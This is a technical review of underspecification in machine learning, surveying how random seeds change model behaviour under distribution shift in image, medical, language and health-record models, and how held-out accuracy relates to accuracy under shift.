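| Diabetic eye disease | 10 | Fine-tuning seed | Images from an unseen camera |
| Skin conditions | 10 | Fine-tuning seed | Accuracy by skin type |
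| Language tasks | 100 per task | 5 pretraining seeds, 20 fine-tuning seeds for each | Gender associations, difficult sentence pairs |
| Acute kidney injury | 15 | Random seed and type of network | Altered hospital records |

An experiment with more models can measure the spread of results more precisely. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.84 to 1.25 times the measured value with 50 models, from 0.69 to 1.83 times with 10, and from 0.60 to 2.87 times with five. The 100 language models come from only five pretraining runs, so they give a rough estimate of the effect of pretraining, however many times the researchers fine-tuned each pretrained model.

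### ImageNet classifiers

The larger of the two ImageNet experiments used 50 copies of ResNet-50, trained from scratch with different seeds. They averaged 75.9% accuracy on clean images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. The standard error for a test of 50,000 images at that accuracy is about 0.2 points, so the copies were practically equally accurate on clean images.

The other 30 models were BiT networks. They all started from the same network, which Google had pretrained on about 300 million images, and differed only in fine-tuning. The table gives each group's average accuracy, with the standard deviation in percentage points in brackets. The corruptions are strong ones from ImageNet-C.

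| Test images | 50 ResNet-50 models | 30 BiT models |
|---|---|---|
| Clean ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies' scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on clean ones. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 copies would typically be about 11 points apart on pixelated images and half a point apart on clean ones. Random variation in the choice of test images can't explain a gap that large, because ImageNet-C contains a pixelated version of each of the 50,000 photographs.

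D'Amour and Heller write that performance on some corruptions varied "by orders of magnitude more" than on the standard test. Among the tests in the table, the largest ratio of standard deviations is a little over 20, which is one order of magnitude, and the ratio for brightness is only two or three.

The copies' results on one corruption also poorly predicted their results on another. D'Amour and Heller highlight one network in a chart of all 50 to show that good performance on one test does not guarantee good performance on the others. An engineer who picked the copy that handled pixelation best might therefore get one that handles motion blur badly.

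Pretraining made the models much more accurate on damaged images but didn't remove the variation. The BiT models varied less than the ResNet-50 models under pixelation and more under altered contrast. Since the BiT models all shared one pretrained network, the experiment doesn't measure any variation a second pretraining run would have added.

On ObjectNet, however, the set of real photographs of household objects in unusual positions, the ResNet-50 models lost 50 points of accuracy with a standard deviation across them of only 0.2 points. Choosing a different seed would have made almost no difference. The same is partly true of pixelation, where the average loss of 56 points is much larger than the differences between the copies. The experiment shows convincingly that the seed can affect robustness to some artificial corruptions, but it gives much less support to the idea that underspecification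 explains most of the accuracy that image classifiers lose under shift.

### Retinal images from a new camera

The first medical pipeline detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The researchers took a network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it ten times with different seeds, using photographs from several types of camera. They stress-tested the resulting models on 287 photographs from a type of camera not used in training, a change that could easily happen when a clinic buys new equipment.

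The ten models' AUCs for separating diseased eyes from healthy ones varied more on images from the new camera than on ordinary held-out images. A small test set adds some variation, so the researchers allowed for sampling error when they compared the two standard deviations. If the true spreads were equal, a difference at least as large as the one they found would arise by chance about 0.7% of the time (p = 0.007).

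Calibration is a more practical concern. Two of the ten models had almost identical calibration curves on each familiar camera but clearly different curves on the new one. AUC can't detect such differences because it depends only on how a model ranks its cases.

Suppose a clinic refers every patient whose predicted probability of disease is above 0.5 to a doctor. In one group of patients photographed with the new camera, 60% have the disease. Model A gives each of them a probability of 0.4 and model B gives 0.6, so the clinic would refer none of them if it used model A and all of them if it used model B. It couldn't have foreseen model A's error from the familiar cameras, and would need correct diagnoses for some of the new images to discover it.

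The evidence for this case is fairly good, although it comes from ten models and one new camera, and another camera might produce more or less variation. The stress test also measures how models differ on photographs, but the effect on patients would depend on the rest of the clinic's procedure.

### Skin conditions and skin type

The second medical pipeline recognises skin conditions from photographs. The researchers again fine-tuned ten copies of a pretrained network, then compared their accuracy within groups of patients defined by skin type, a classification based on skin tone and how the skin responds to sunlight. Overall accuracy hardly changed with the seed, but accuracy within the skin-type groups varied more, so some copies appeared to treat the groups less equally than others.

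The smaller groups make this result hard to interpret. Two models that differ in which cases they get right can come out with different accuracies merely because of which photographs happen to be in the test. If exactly one of the two models is right on a share $d$ of $n$ photographs, and neither model is better in the long run, the difference between their measured accuracies has a standard error of

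$$\sqrt{d/n}.$$

With $d=0.1$, this is 0.5 percentage points for a test of 4,000 photographs and 1.6 points for a group of 400. Differences within groups should therefore be larger even if the seed has no particular effect on fairness.

When the researchers allowed for this sampling noise, only skin type IV showed more variation than expected (p = 0.03). They treated the analysis as exploratory, and because they examined several groups, this result is weaker evidence than the p value alone would suggest. If there were no real effect, at least one of five independent tests would give a p value of 0.03 or lower about 14% of the time.

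According to D'Amour and Heller, the skin type labels may also contain errors, because laypeople trained by dermatologists estimated them from existing photographs. Random errors would mix the groups and tend to hide real differences between them, so the weak result doesn't show that the seed is harmless here. But the evidence is considerably weaker than for the retinal images. The blog post presents the variation across skin types on the same level as the camera result, which the statistics do not justify.

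### Gender associations in BERT

For language, the researchers used BERT, a model that Google released in 2018 and that many other systems build on. Pretraining teaches BERT to fill in missing words in a large collection of text. To separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning, they pretrained BERT five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each version 20 times on each task. If the pretraining seed matters, the 20 models that share a pretrained version should resemble one another more than they resemble the other 80.

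One task was to rate how similar two sentences are in meaning. The stress test took a sentence about a person in some occupation, such as a nurse, and compared it with one about a man and one about a woman. The contrast is

$$g=\text{sim}(\text{nurse},\text{woman})-\text{sim}(\text{nurse},\text{man}),$$

where $\text{sim}$ is the model's similarity rating for the two sentences. The researchers calculated this for many occupations and correlated the results with the percentage of women in each occupation according to US labour statistics. A correlation near 0 means that the ratings don't follow the gender balance of occupations, and a correlation near 1 means that they follow it closely.

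Across the 100 models, the correlation ranged from about 0.3 to about 0.7, so the gender balance accounted for about 9% to 49% of the variation in $g$. A company using one of these models to match job applications with job descriptions could end up with a weak or a fairly strong gender association without changing anything it would consider a decision.

The researchers ran a similar test on pronoun resolution, the task of working out whom a word such as "she" refers to. The models again differed in how strongly their answers followed occupational statistics, and their accuracy on the ordinary test gave little indication of this. On both tasks, models with the same pretraining tended to behave alike. When an engineer downloads a pretrained model, part of its behaviour therefore comes from the random seed someone else used in pretraining, and fine-tuning again with a new seed will not fully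 undo it.

A high correlation is acceptable in some uses. If all we know about a person is that they are a nurse, "she" is statistically the more likely pronoun. The test measures how much the models differ in their reliance on gender, but how much reliance is acceptable depends on the intended use. This is an example of underspecification because neither the task's training data nor its held-out test specifies that amount.

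### Sentence pairs that defeat word matching

The other language experiments concern *natural language inference*, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In the usual training data, a second sentence that repeats most of the first one's words often follows from it, so a model can get many examples right by counting shared words.

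Stress tests for this task contain pairs on which such shortcuts fail. "The doctor paid the actor" shares almost all its words with "The doctor was paid by the actor" but doesn't follow from it. Other tests include antonyms, calculations and misspelled words. All the models scored about the same on the ordinary test, but their scores varied more on the stress tests, and the pretraining seed noticeably affected scores on several of these tests.

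McCoy, Min and Linzen had already found a more striking example in 2019, when they fine-tuned a single pretrained BERT 100 times. The resulting copies all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ordinary test, but their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on pairs that swap the subject and the object, such as "The lawyer visited the doctor" and "The doctor visited the lawyer". Apparently, only some of the copies had learned to make any use of word order.

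This result comes from 100 runs, and the difference is far larger than sampling noise, which makes it some of the strongest evidence for seed effects in language models. But it concerns one narrow kind of sentence, and a 66-point spread there doesn't imply a similar spread on ordinary text.

### Predicting kidney injury from hospital records

The last deep-learning case uses the electronic health records of 703,782 US Department of Veterans Affairs patients. The models predict *acute kidney injury*, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours in advance. The researchers trained 15 recurrent networks, which process a patient's record in the order of events, using five seeds for each of three network types.

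A hospital record contains *physiological* signals, such as the level of creatinine in the blood, which rises when the kidneys fail. It also contains *operational* signals, such as the time of a blood test or which other tests the doctor ordered with it. Tests ordered at three in the morning suggest that someone was worried about the patient, and a model can use that to predict trouble. But another hospital may routinely draw blood from all its patients at night, and a model that relies heavily on timing would raise many false alarms there.

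To measure this reliance, the researchers changed the times and selection of laboratory tests in the records but kept the results that matter most for diagnosing kidney injury. A model that relied only on physiology should give nearly the same predictions. The 15 models performed similarly on held-out data but responded differently to the changes, even when they were of the same type and differed only in their random seed. For some patients, the changes could switch one model's prediction from kidney injury to no kidney injury and leave another's unchanged.

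This task may also involve a structural failure. A doctor's decision to order tests may reflect something missing from the record, such as how ill the patient looks. If so, as with surgical ink on skin photographs, the best predictor for the original hospitals would have to use that decision. The seed affects how much a model relies on test orders, but picking the least reliant of the 15 models would not remove the dependence.

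The large number of patients makes the held-out scores precise, but there were only five seeds per network type. That is enough to show that differences exist, but too few to measure their usual size very well. The altered records were also artificial, and a test at a second hospital with different routines would be more persuasive.

### The 2022 journal version

The journal version rewords the abstract but keeps the main conclusion and the same application areas, which are computer vision, medical imaging, language, health records and genomics. The 2020 abstract describes underspecification as common in modern pipelines, "such as those based on deep learning". In the journal abstract, D'Amour, Moldovan and colleagues instead describe it as common in pipelines that mainly validate their models on held-out data from the training distribution.

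The later wording fits the evidence better. The genetic scores were linear models and the epidemic model had two parameters, so deep networks can't be the only cause. The later wording also implies that stricter validation could make a pipeline less underspecified even if its network and training data stayed the same.

### Twenty-five versions of BERT

Five pretraining runs are too few to measure the effect of pretraining precisely. For *The MultiBERTs* (2021), Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues pretrained a smaller version of BERT 25 times, changing only the initial weights and the order of the training examples. Most of the team was at Google, and three members had worked on the 2020 study. Each run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's TPU chips. The researchers released all 25 models, along with 140 snapshots taken during five of the runs.

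Sellam and colleagues were mainly concerned that scientists were drawing conclusions about BERT from a single training run. Most of the thousands of papers on BERT used the one version that Google had released, so a finding might be true of BERT's design and training in general or might be an accident of that run. On most standard language tasks, the original model's score fell within the range of the 25 new ones, but it beat all of them at recognising when two questions mean the same thing and did worse than all of them at answering questions about a passage. Sellam and colleagues didn't have the exact original data and trained for twice as many steps, so they think that differences in the training set-up, as well as chance, may explain these exceptions.

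Google researchers repeated the measurement of gender associations in pronoun resolution. The correlation with occupational statistics, averaged within each pretraining run, was 0.45 with a spread of 0.11 across runs. The spread would have been about 0.05 if pretraining had made no difference. The larger observed spread confirms, with five times as many runs, the 2020 finding that pretraining affects the strength of the association.

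With a spread this large, a single model can be misleading. If 0.11 is the standard deviation between runs, an estimate of the average correlation has a standard error of 0.11 with one run, 0.049 with five and 0.022 with 25. Suppose a change to the training data lowers the true average from 0.45 to 0.35. If a scientist compares one old model with one new model, trained from different seeds, the difference between them has a standard error of $0.11\times\sqrt2\approx0.16$, which is larger than the true effect of 0.10. The new model would look worse than the old one in about a quarter of such comparisons. With 25 models of each kind, the standard error falls to 0.03 and the improvement is easy to see.

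For such comparisons, Sellam and colleagues propose a method called the *Multi-Bootstrap*. It estimates the average score over $n_s$ seeds,

$$\hat\theta=\frac1{n_s}\sum_{j=1}^{n_s}\hat L(S_j),$$

where $\hat L(S_j)$ is the test score of the model with seed $S_j$. To find the uncertainty in this average, a computer draws a new set of $n_s$ seeds at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats, and separately draws a new test set in the same way. It recalculates the average and repeats the process many times. The spread of the results reflects both the limited number of seeds and the limited number of test examples. Resampling only the test examples, as many papers do, treats the one available model as if it were the only one that training could have produced.

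The comparison is more precise if the researcher can apply a change to each pretrained model and compare the result with the unmodified version, because differences between seeds that affect both versions equally then cancel. Sellam and colleagues used this method to study whether training on text with swapped genders reduces bias, and found that it can measure effects that may not be visible in a single model.

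### Repeated pretraining of generative models

BERT fills in gaps in existing text. PolyPythias, a collection that van der Wal and colleagues published in 2025, extends the experiment to models that generate text one token at a time, the kind that chat assistants are built on. It adds 45 training runs to the existing Pythia models, with nine new seeds for each of five sizes between 14 million and 410 million parameters, bringing the total to ten runs per size.

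The PolyPythias results were more reassuring than the stress tests on BERT. Across seeds and model sizes, performance on language tasks and the models' internal representations developed very similarly during training, except in a few outlier runs where training was unstable. The two sets of findings are compatible because PolyPythias mainly examined standard performance and the course of training, while the 2020 study looked for behaviour that standard tests miss. Copies of a model that learn at the same pace and reach the same scores can still differ on pairs of sentences with swapped subjects and objects.

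Neither collection shows how a new seed would change a current chat assistant. The largest PolyPythias model has 410 million parameters, and these models were not trained with human feedback and reinforcement learning, as assistants are. Larger models might vary less because they learn more of what the small ones miss, or the later training stages might add variation. Repeating the whole process at full scale with different seeds would settle the question, but it would require several complete training runs.

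### Fifty radar classifiers

A later image experiment found a much wider spread than the one on ImageNet. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) trained 50 copies of a 20-layer network, each with different random initial weights, to recognise ten kinds of target in radar images. The training images were simulated, with heavy noise added, and showed the targets from a low angle. One test set contained 114 real radar images of two of the ten targets, taken from a much higher angle.

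On simulated images similar to the training data, accuracy ranged from 87.7% to 97.0%. On the real images from the higher angle, it ranged from 10.5% to 95.6% and averaged 53.9%. The worst copy did no better than chance, which is about 10% with ten classes. With 114 images, the standard error is at most about 5 percentage points, which is small compared with the 85-point range.

This isn't an exact repetition of the 2020 procedure, because a gap of nine points on familiar images means that the copies were not all equally good to begin with. But the spread on the new angle remains wide for copies that did match. Rainey and colleagues report four of the networks in detail:

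| Network | Simulated images | Real images, familiar angle | Real images, new angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95.7% | 69.0% | 26.3% |
| B | 93.7% | 79.9% | 67.5% |
| C | 94.3% | 81.1% | 44.7% |
| D | 96.1% | 87.2% | 80.7% |

Networks A and D were almost equally accurate on the simulated images, but D was three times as accurate on real images from the new angle. An engineer who validated the networks on real images from the familiar angle would have seen a reason to avoid A. The same check wouldn't have helped in choosing between B and C, which differed by about one point on those images and by 23 points on the new angle.

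The researchers also tried a detector that flags an image as unfamiliar when the network's internal values for it are far from those of the training images. It flagged most of the high-angle images for all four networks, but it flagged the most for D, the most accurate of the four. Across all 50 copies, accuracy on the high-angle images had a correlation of only 0.02 with the share of them that the detector accepted as familiar, so the detector couldn't be used to identify which copies would still work.

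## Whether test accuracy predicts accuracy under shift

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found that held-out accuracy is a very good guide to accuracy under many shifts, whereas the seed experiments suggest that it is a poor guide to how a network will behave on new data. Miller, Taori and colleagues tested more than 3,000 models, from logistic regression and nearest neighbours to convolutional networks and transformers, and plotted each model's accuracy under shift against its held-out accuracy. For many of the shifts, the points fell almost exactly on one line.

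The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in accuracy under shift that the line accounts for.

| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, newly collected photographs | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, ImageNet pictures of the same classes | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, brightness | 519 | 0.940 |
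| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Computer-rendered household objects | New lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

On several shifts, old and new methods fell on the same line relating test accuracy to accuracy under shift. Training for longer, using more data from the same source or adjusting settings such as model size changed both accuracies but kept the model on that line.

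The models still lost accuracy under shift, but by a predictable amount. The line is straight on the *probit* scale, which converts an accuracy into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% about 1 and 97.7% about 2. If $a_P$ is held-out accuracy, $a_Q$ is accuracy under shift and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of the bell curve, the line is

$$\Phi^{-1}(a_Q)=m\,\Phi^{-1}(a_P)+c .$$

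For CIFAR-10.1, *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports $m=0.842$ and $c=-0.216$, fitted to models from the same collection. With these values, a held-out accuracy of 80% corresponds to 69% on the new photographs, 90% to 81% and 95% to 88%.

### A simple model of the line

Miller and colleagues show how such a line can arise. Suppose that two classes have bell-shaped inputs with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction, centred on $\mu$ and $-\mu$. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ is then right with probability $\Phi\bigl(\theta^\top\mu/(\sigma\|\theta\|)\bigr)$. Now let a shift multiply the centres by $\alpha$ and the standard deviation by $\gamma$, and also move the centres a distance $\beta$ along some direction $\Delta$ of length 1. Substituting the new values gives

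$$\Phi^{-1}(a_Q)=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(a_P)+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\|\theta\|}.$$

The first term is a line that all the classifiers share, and the second is a classifier's distance from it, which depends on the cosine of the angle between $\theta$ and $\Delta$. If $\Delta$ is random, the cosine is typically about $1/\sqrt d$ in $d$ dimensions, or 0.003 for $d=100{,}000$, so all the classifiers lie very close to the line.

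The result holds only if the direction of the shift is unrelated to what the classifiers have learned. The random-feature calculation in the 2020 underspecification study instead uses a shift aimed at one model's mistakes. The two theoretical results are therefore compatible, and the practical question is which kind of shift a deployed model will encounter.

### Shifts that break the line

The clearest exception is Camelyon17, a collection of breast-tissue images whose shifted test set comes from a hospital that supplied no training data. Models with 95% held-out accuracy ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. Neither averaging each model's results over ten training runs nor pretraining on ImageNet removed the variation, but strong data augmentation reduced it considerably.

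Some of the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C also gave irregular results. When Miller and colleagues added independent random noise to every pixel, $R^2$ was only 0.44. When they gave the noise the same correlations between pixels as the CIFAR-10 images, $R^2$ rose to 0.93. This fits their model, in which the linear relationship holds if a shift rescales the existing variation but can fail if the shift adds variation in new directions. Independent noise adds a lot of variation in directions where natural images have hardly any.

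Pretrained models sometimes follow a different line relating test accuracy to accuracy under shift. ImageNet networks that classify CIFAR-10 images without any training on CIFAR-10 lose less accuracy on the new photographs than the usual line predicts.

### How both findings can hold

A strong correlation across many models is compatible with a weak one across seeds. Suppose that each model's accuracy under shift equals its held-out accuracy plus a *residual*, which varies independently from model to model. (Subtracting a constant for the average loss would change nothing here.) If held-out accuracy has a standard deviation of $s$ and the residual has one of $r$, the correlation between the two accuracies is

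$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+r^2}}.$$

| Models compared | $s$, in points | $r$, in points | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many different models | 10 | 1 | 0.995 |
| Seeds of one model | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Many different models | 10 | 2.4 | 0.97 |
| Seeds of one model | 0.1 | 2.4 | 0.04 |

The residuals in the first two rows are the same size. A residual of 1 point is barely visible on the plot when models' held-out accuracies are far apart, but it accounts for almost all the variation under shift among seeds with nearly equal held-out accuracy.

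The 2.4 points in the last two rows are the standard deviation in accuracy across the 50 ResNet-50 copies on pixelated images, the largest seed effect in the 2020 ImageNet table. With residuals this large, test accuracy and accuracy under shift would still have a correlation of 0.97 across a wide range of models. Models can therefore fall close to a straight line even when the best and worst seeds differ by about 11 points.

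Miller and colleagues make a stronger conjecture for some shifts, including CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet to ImageNetV2. They propose that every model trained in the ordinary way on the original data stays within 1 percentage point of the line. If they are right, the choice of seed barely affects average accuracy on those shifts. The conjecture doesn't cover Camelyon17 or pixelation.

### When the residual matters

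The residual matters to someone choosing between two models when it is large compared with the difference in their held-out accuracies. If the residuals are normally distributed, the model with the better held-out score does worse under shift with probability $\Phi\bigl(-g/(r\sqrt2)\bigr)$, where $g$ is its lead in percentage points and $r$ is the standard deviation of the residuals.

| Lead on the held-out test | Worse under shift, $r=1$ | Worse under shift, $r=13$ |
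|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.02% | 39% |
| 1 point | 24% | 48% |
| 0.2 points | 44% | 50% |

Results spread evenly between 50% and 95%, as on Camelyon17, would give a residual of roughly 13 points. When the residual is 1 point, an engineer can safely prefer a model that leads by 5 points in test accuracy, but choosing one that leads by 0.2 points is little better than choosing at random. When the residual is 13 points, even a 5-point lead is weak evidence that a model will be more accurate under shift.

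How much the residual matters also depends on how many mistakes the model already makes. A drop in accuracy from 98% to 97% increases the number of mistakes by 50%, while a drop from 50% to 49% increases it by only 2%.

The line also describes only average accuracy. Even if it fit perfectly, the BERT models that differed in their gender associations could all lie on it, and so could two skin-condition models that make their mistakes on different groups of patients. A model's position on the line therefore doesn't show whether it meets requirements such as avoiding gender stereotypes or working well for every patient group.

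### Lucky seeds and sampling noise

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) attributes most of the difference in accuracy between seeds on an ordinary test set to which examples the set happens to contain. Jordan trained a 9-layer network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10 with different seeds. Accuracy on the 10,000 test images had a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points.

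When the test images were split into halves, the quarter of training runs that scored best on one half were only 0.02 percentage points more accurate than average on the other. An engineer who retrained many times and kept the best-scoring network would therefore gain almost no accuracy on new images from the same source.

The mistakes behaved like separate coin tosses. In one pair of images, 36.2% of the networks got the first right and 60.7% the second. If the two results were independent, 21.97% would get both right, and the observed share was 21.83%. Jordan calculated how much accuracy would vary if all the mistakes were independent, and subtracted that variance from the observed one. In standard deviations, the observed value was 0.149 points and the expected value 0.145, which leaves about

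$$\sqrt{0.149^2-0.145^2}\approx0.03$$

points of real difference in quality between runs.

Shifted data gave a different result. Jordan trained 1,000 ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet and estimated the real differences on five test sets:

| Test images | Standard deviation between seeds, without sampling noise |
|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.034 points |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.071 points |
| ObjectNet | 0.179 points |
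| ImageNet-R, drawings and other renditions | 0.181 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch, sketches | 0.257 points |

The real differences were five to eight times as large on the last three sets as on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Results on one set also barely predicted results on another. $R^2$ was below 0.01 for every pair of test sets except ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, where it was 0.14, probably because both contain many sketches.

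This supports the 2020 study's main claim more than it weakens it. If the ResNet-50 copies resembled Jordan's networks, most of their 0.1-point spread on clean images was sampling noise, so their true accuracies were even closer than their scores suggest. Sampling noise can't explain the 2.4-point spread on pixelated images, because independent mistakes on 50,000 images would produce a spread of less than 0.2 points. But the effects on real photographs and drawings are small. On sketches, where the seed mattered most, one would have to train about 50 networks to expect two that differ by more than 1 point.

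### Why models disagree more when they are less accurate

Models usually disagree more under shift, but this alone doesn't show that the training data constrains their predictions less there, because lower accuracy also allows more disagreement. Two networks that are both right on an image must agree on it, so two networks with 99% accuracy can disagree on at most 2% of images, while two with 60% accuracy can disagree on up to 80%.

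In one case the relation is exact. Let $q_c$ be the share of training runs that assign an image to class $c$. Two runs picked at random then disagree with probability

$$\sum_c q_c(1-q_c).$$

Let $q_c$ be the share of runs that assign an image to class $c$. Two runs then disagree on that image with probability $\sum_c q_c(1-q_c)$. Suppose the shares are calibrated, so that among images that 30% of the runs call a cat, 30% really are cats. The true class is then $c$ with probability $q_c$, and a run misses it with probability $1-q_c$, so the chance of a mistake is the same sum. Average disagreement therefore equals the average error rate. Jordan gives this proof of a result that Jiang and colleagues published in 2021. A rise in errors from 5% to 40% would then raise disagreement by the same amount, simply because the images are harder.

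The measured spread in accuracy also grows with the error rate. For two classes and calibrated shares, sampling noise alone gives a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{e/2n}$, where $e$ is the error rate and $n$ is the number of test examples. This is 0.16 percentage points for a 5% error rate on 10,000 examples, and 1.2 points for a 30% error rate on 1,000 examples. Equally good models can therefore score very differently on a small, difficult stress test.

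Calibration often fails under shift, and disagreement between networks can then underestimate their error rate, as in the earlier example where every network mistakes a fox for a cat.

### When better test scores go with worse results

On some datasets the relation reverses. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022), Teney, Oh and colleagues took ten networks pretrained with different seeds, kept all but the last layer fixed, and retrained that layer on Camelyon17 with ten seeds for one to ten passes through the data. In most groups of models that shared a pretrained network, further training slightly raised held-out accuracy but lowered accuracy at the new hospital.

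The range of held-out accuracies was narrow, so the researchers also trained 24,000 last layers with an extra loss term that encouraged them to rely on different features. Accuracy at the new hospital rose with held-out accuracy up to a point and then fell. Without the extra term, the researchers also found inverse correlations, to varying extents, on four of five other datasets.

The cause is what the 2020 study called a structural failure. In the earlier example of skin lesions, the network that relies on surgical ink is more accurate than the sound one on held-out photographs but should be less accurate on photographs without ink. On a plot of accuracy under shift against held-out accuracy, a line through these two networks would slope downwards, and an engineer who chose by held-out accuracy would pick the wrong one.

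Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed such cases because of how those studies selected models. When Teney and colleagues kept only the layers trained for ten passes and plotted all the pretrained networks together, the falling trends disappeared and the points formed a vertical line. If a study keeps only models with excellent held-out accuracy, it excludes any that have somewhat lower held-out accuracy but do better under shift.

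This experiment is convincing evidence that inverse correlations occur on real data, but it doesn't show how common they are. The clearest trends came from retrained last layers rather than complete networks. Methods that build in knowledge about the task have exceeded the experiment's best accuracies both on held-out data and at the new hospital, so the trade-off isn't a fixed property of Camelyon17.

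Wrong labels can produce the same reversal. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained more than 400 models on satellite images in which the region was misleadingly associated with the label. With correct labels, held-out accuracy and accuracy under shift rose together. When the researchers corrupted labels with probability 0.5 and the models memorised them all, the correlation became negative. Among models that did not memorise every label, the correlation was weaker but still positive.

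To memorise a wrong label, a linear classifier must put weight on features unrelated to the class, which makes it vulnerable to shifts in those features. Suppose it has a weight of 0.05 on each of 100 such features, and a shift moves each of them by 0.3 in the harmful direction. The score changes by $100\times0.05\times0.3=1.5$, enough to turn a correct score of 1 into an incorrect one of $-0.5$. With 25 such features, the score changes by only 0.375 and the prediction stays correct. Adding training data with the same share of wrong labels gives the classifier more wrong labels to memorise. In simulations, this raised held-out accuracy but lowered accuracy under shift.

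The calculation assumes that the changes mostly push against the weights. In the model that produces a straight line, the direction is random and the changes largely cancel out. The noise in the satellite experiment was also extreme. On handwritten digits with misleading colours, the correlation stayed positive at low levels of label noise and turned negative only at higher levels.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

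To check whether a line holds for a new shift, one normally needs labelled examples from it, which are often expensive. Baek and colleagues found a way around this for some shifts. Whether two networks agree can be counted without labels, and when accuracies lie on a line, so do agreements, with nearly the same slope and offset. This gives a method of prediction:

1. On held-out data, measure each network's accuracy and how often each pair of networks agrees.
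2. Count how often the same pairs agree on unlabelled shifted data.
3. Fit a line through the pairs' two agreement rates on the probit scale.
4. Use that line to convert each network's held-out accuracy into a prediction of its accuracy under shift.

For a network with 95% held-out accuracy, the agreement line for CIFAR-10.1 gives 88.6%, close to the 87.9% on the accuracy line. The gap is larger on CIFAR-10.2, another newly collected set, where the agreement line gives 87.6% and the accuracy line gives 83.6%. The researchers report an average error of at most 2 percentage points on datasets where the agreements lie on a line.

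An engineer can partly check whether the method will work by seeing whether the agreements form a line. On Camelyon17, neither the agreements ($R^2=0.23$) nor the accuracies ($R^2=0.26$) did. The method was less accurate on such datasets, though still better than the alternatives the researchers tried. The agreement and accuracy lines had matching slopes only for neural networks, not for methods such as random forests or nearest neighbours.

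No method can predict accuracy under every shift without making assumptions about the shift. The same unlabelled images could have two different sets of correct answers, and a method that uses only the images would predict the same accuracy for both. A method based on confidence alone would miss the drop in accuracy in the earlier example of blurred photographs, because blurring left the confidence of every prediction unchanged.

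*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten of these methods on 29 datasets, using 1,444 trained models. Some methods use confidence, some use agreement, and others measure how far apart the classes lie in a network's internal values. Most ranked accuracies well on artificial corruptions such as blur and noise, but generally failed on natural shifts such as new camera locations, backgrounds or patient groups. Earlier studies tested mainly on corruptions, which made the methods look more dependable than they are.

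### Warning signs before deployment

Two studies from 2026 look for warning signs without using any shifted data at prediction time. Monin (2026), in *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, trained small convolutional networks to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9. A coloured pixel in the corner of every training image showed which group the digit belonged to. In many runs, accuracy on images without the pixel stayed close to training accuracy for a while and then fell behind. A simple statistical model used the previous 100 training steps to predict whether a lasting gap of more than 5 points would open within the next 200. Its inputs included the network's loss, confidence and rate of change.

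The predictor was right 74% of the time on new runs, where guessing would give 50%. In runs where no gap appeared, it raised a false alarm at about 3% of the points tested. Its accuracy fell to 58% on a different type of network, where a version that used only the network's confidence and entropy reached 65% and one that used only parameters and gradients reached 38%.

These results come from a toy problem with a perfect shortcut, and Monin doesn't claim that they extend to larger models or other shifts. He also left out runs in which the gap opened early. He needed labelled images without the pixel to build the predictor, and an engineer who doesn't know the shortcut wouldn't have them.

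Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, studied how well networks transfer to new classes after training, once a new last layer is fitted. Networks with nearly identical held-out accuracy differed markedly in how well they transferred. The *effective dimension* of a network's internal values predicted transfer better than held-out accuracy did. It is roughly the number of independent directions in which those values vary among images of one class.

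The researchers checked this on 20 ImageNet architectures, each with an older version and a newer one that had higher test accuracy. The older version transferred better where it had a higher effective dimension and a higher value of a related measure. The experiment used networks with a new last layer, so it doesn't show whether the same measures predict an unchanged network's accuracy on blurred photos of trucks or slides from another hospital.

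## What could justify trust outside the training data

The case against relying on a held-out score alone has three premises:

1. A held-out test certifies average performance on the training distribution $P$.
2. The pipeline may return any model in the near-optimal set $\mathcal F^*$.
3. The models in $\mathcal F^*$ behave differently on some other distribution $Q$.

If all three are true, we can't use the held-out score alone to guarantee how a model will behave on $Q$. A model that will do well on $Q$ and one that will do badly can have the same score, so any rule based only on the score must accept both or reject both. In their 2020 study of underspecification, Moldovan and colleagues compare the held-out test to a contract that covers a model's average performance on future data from $P$.

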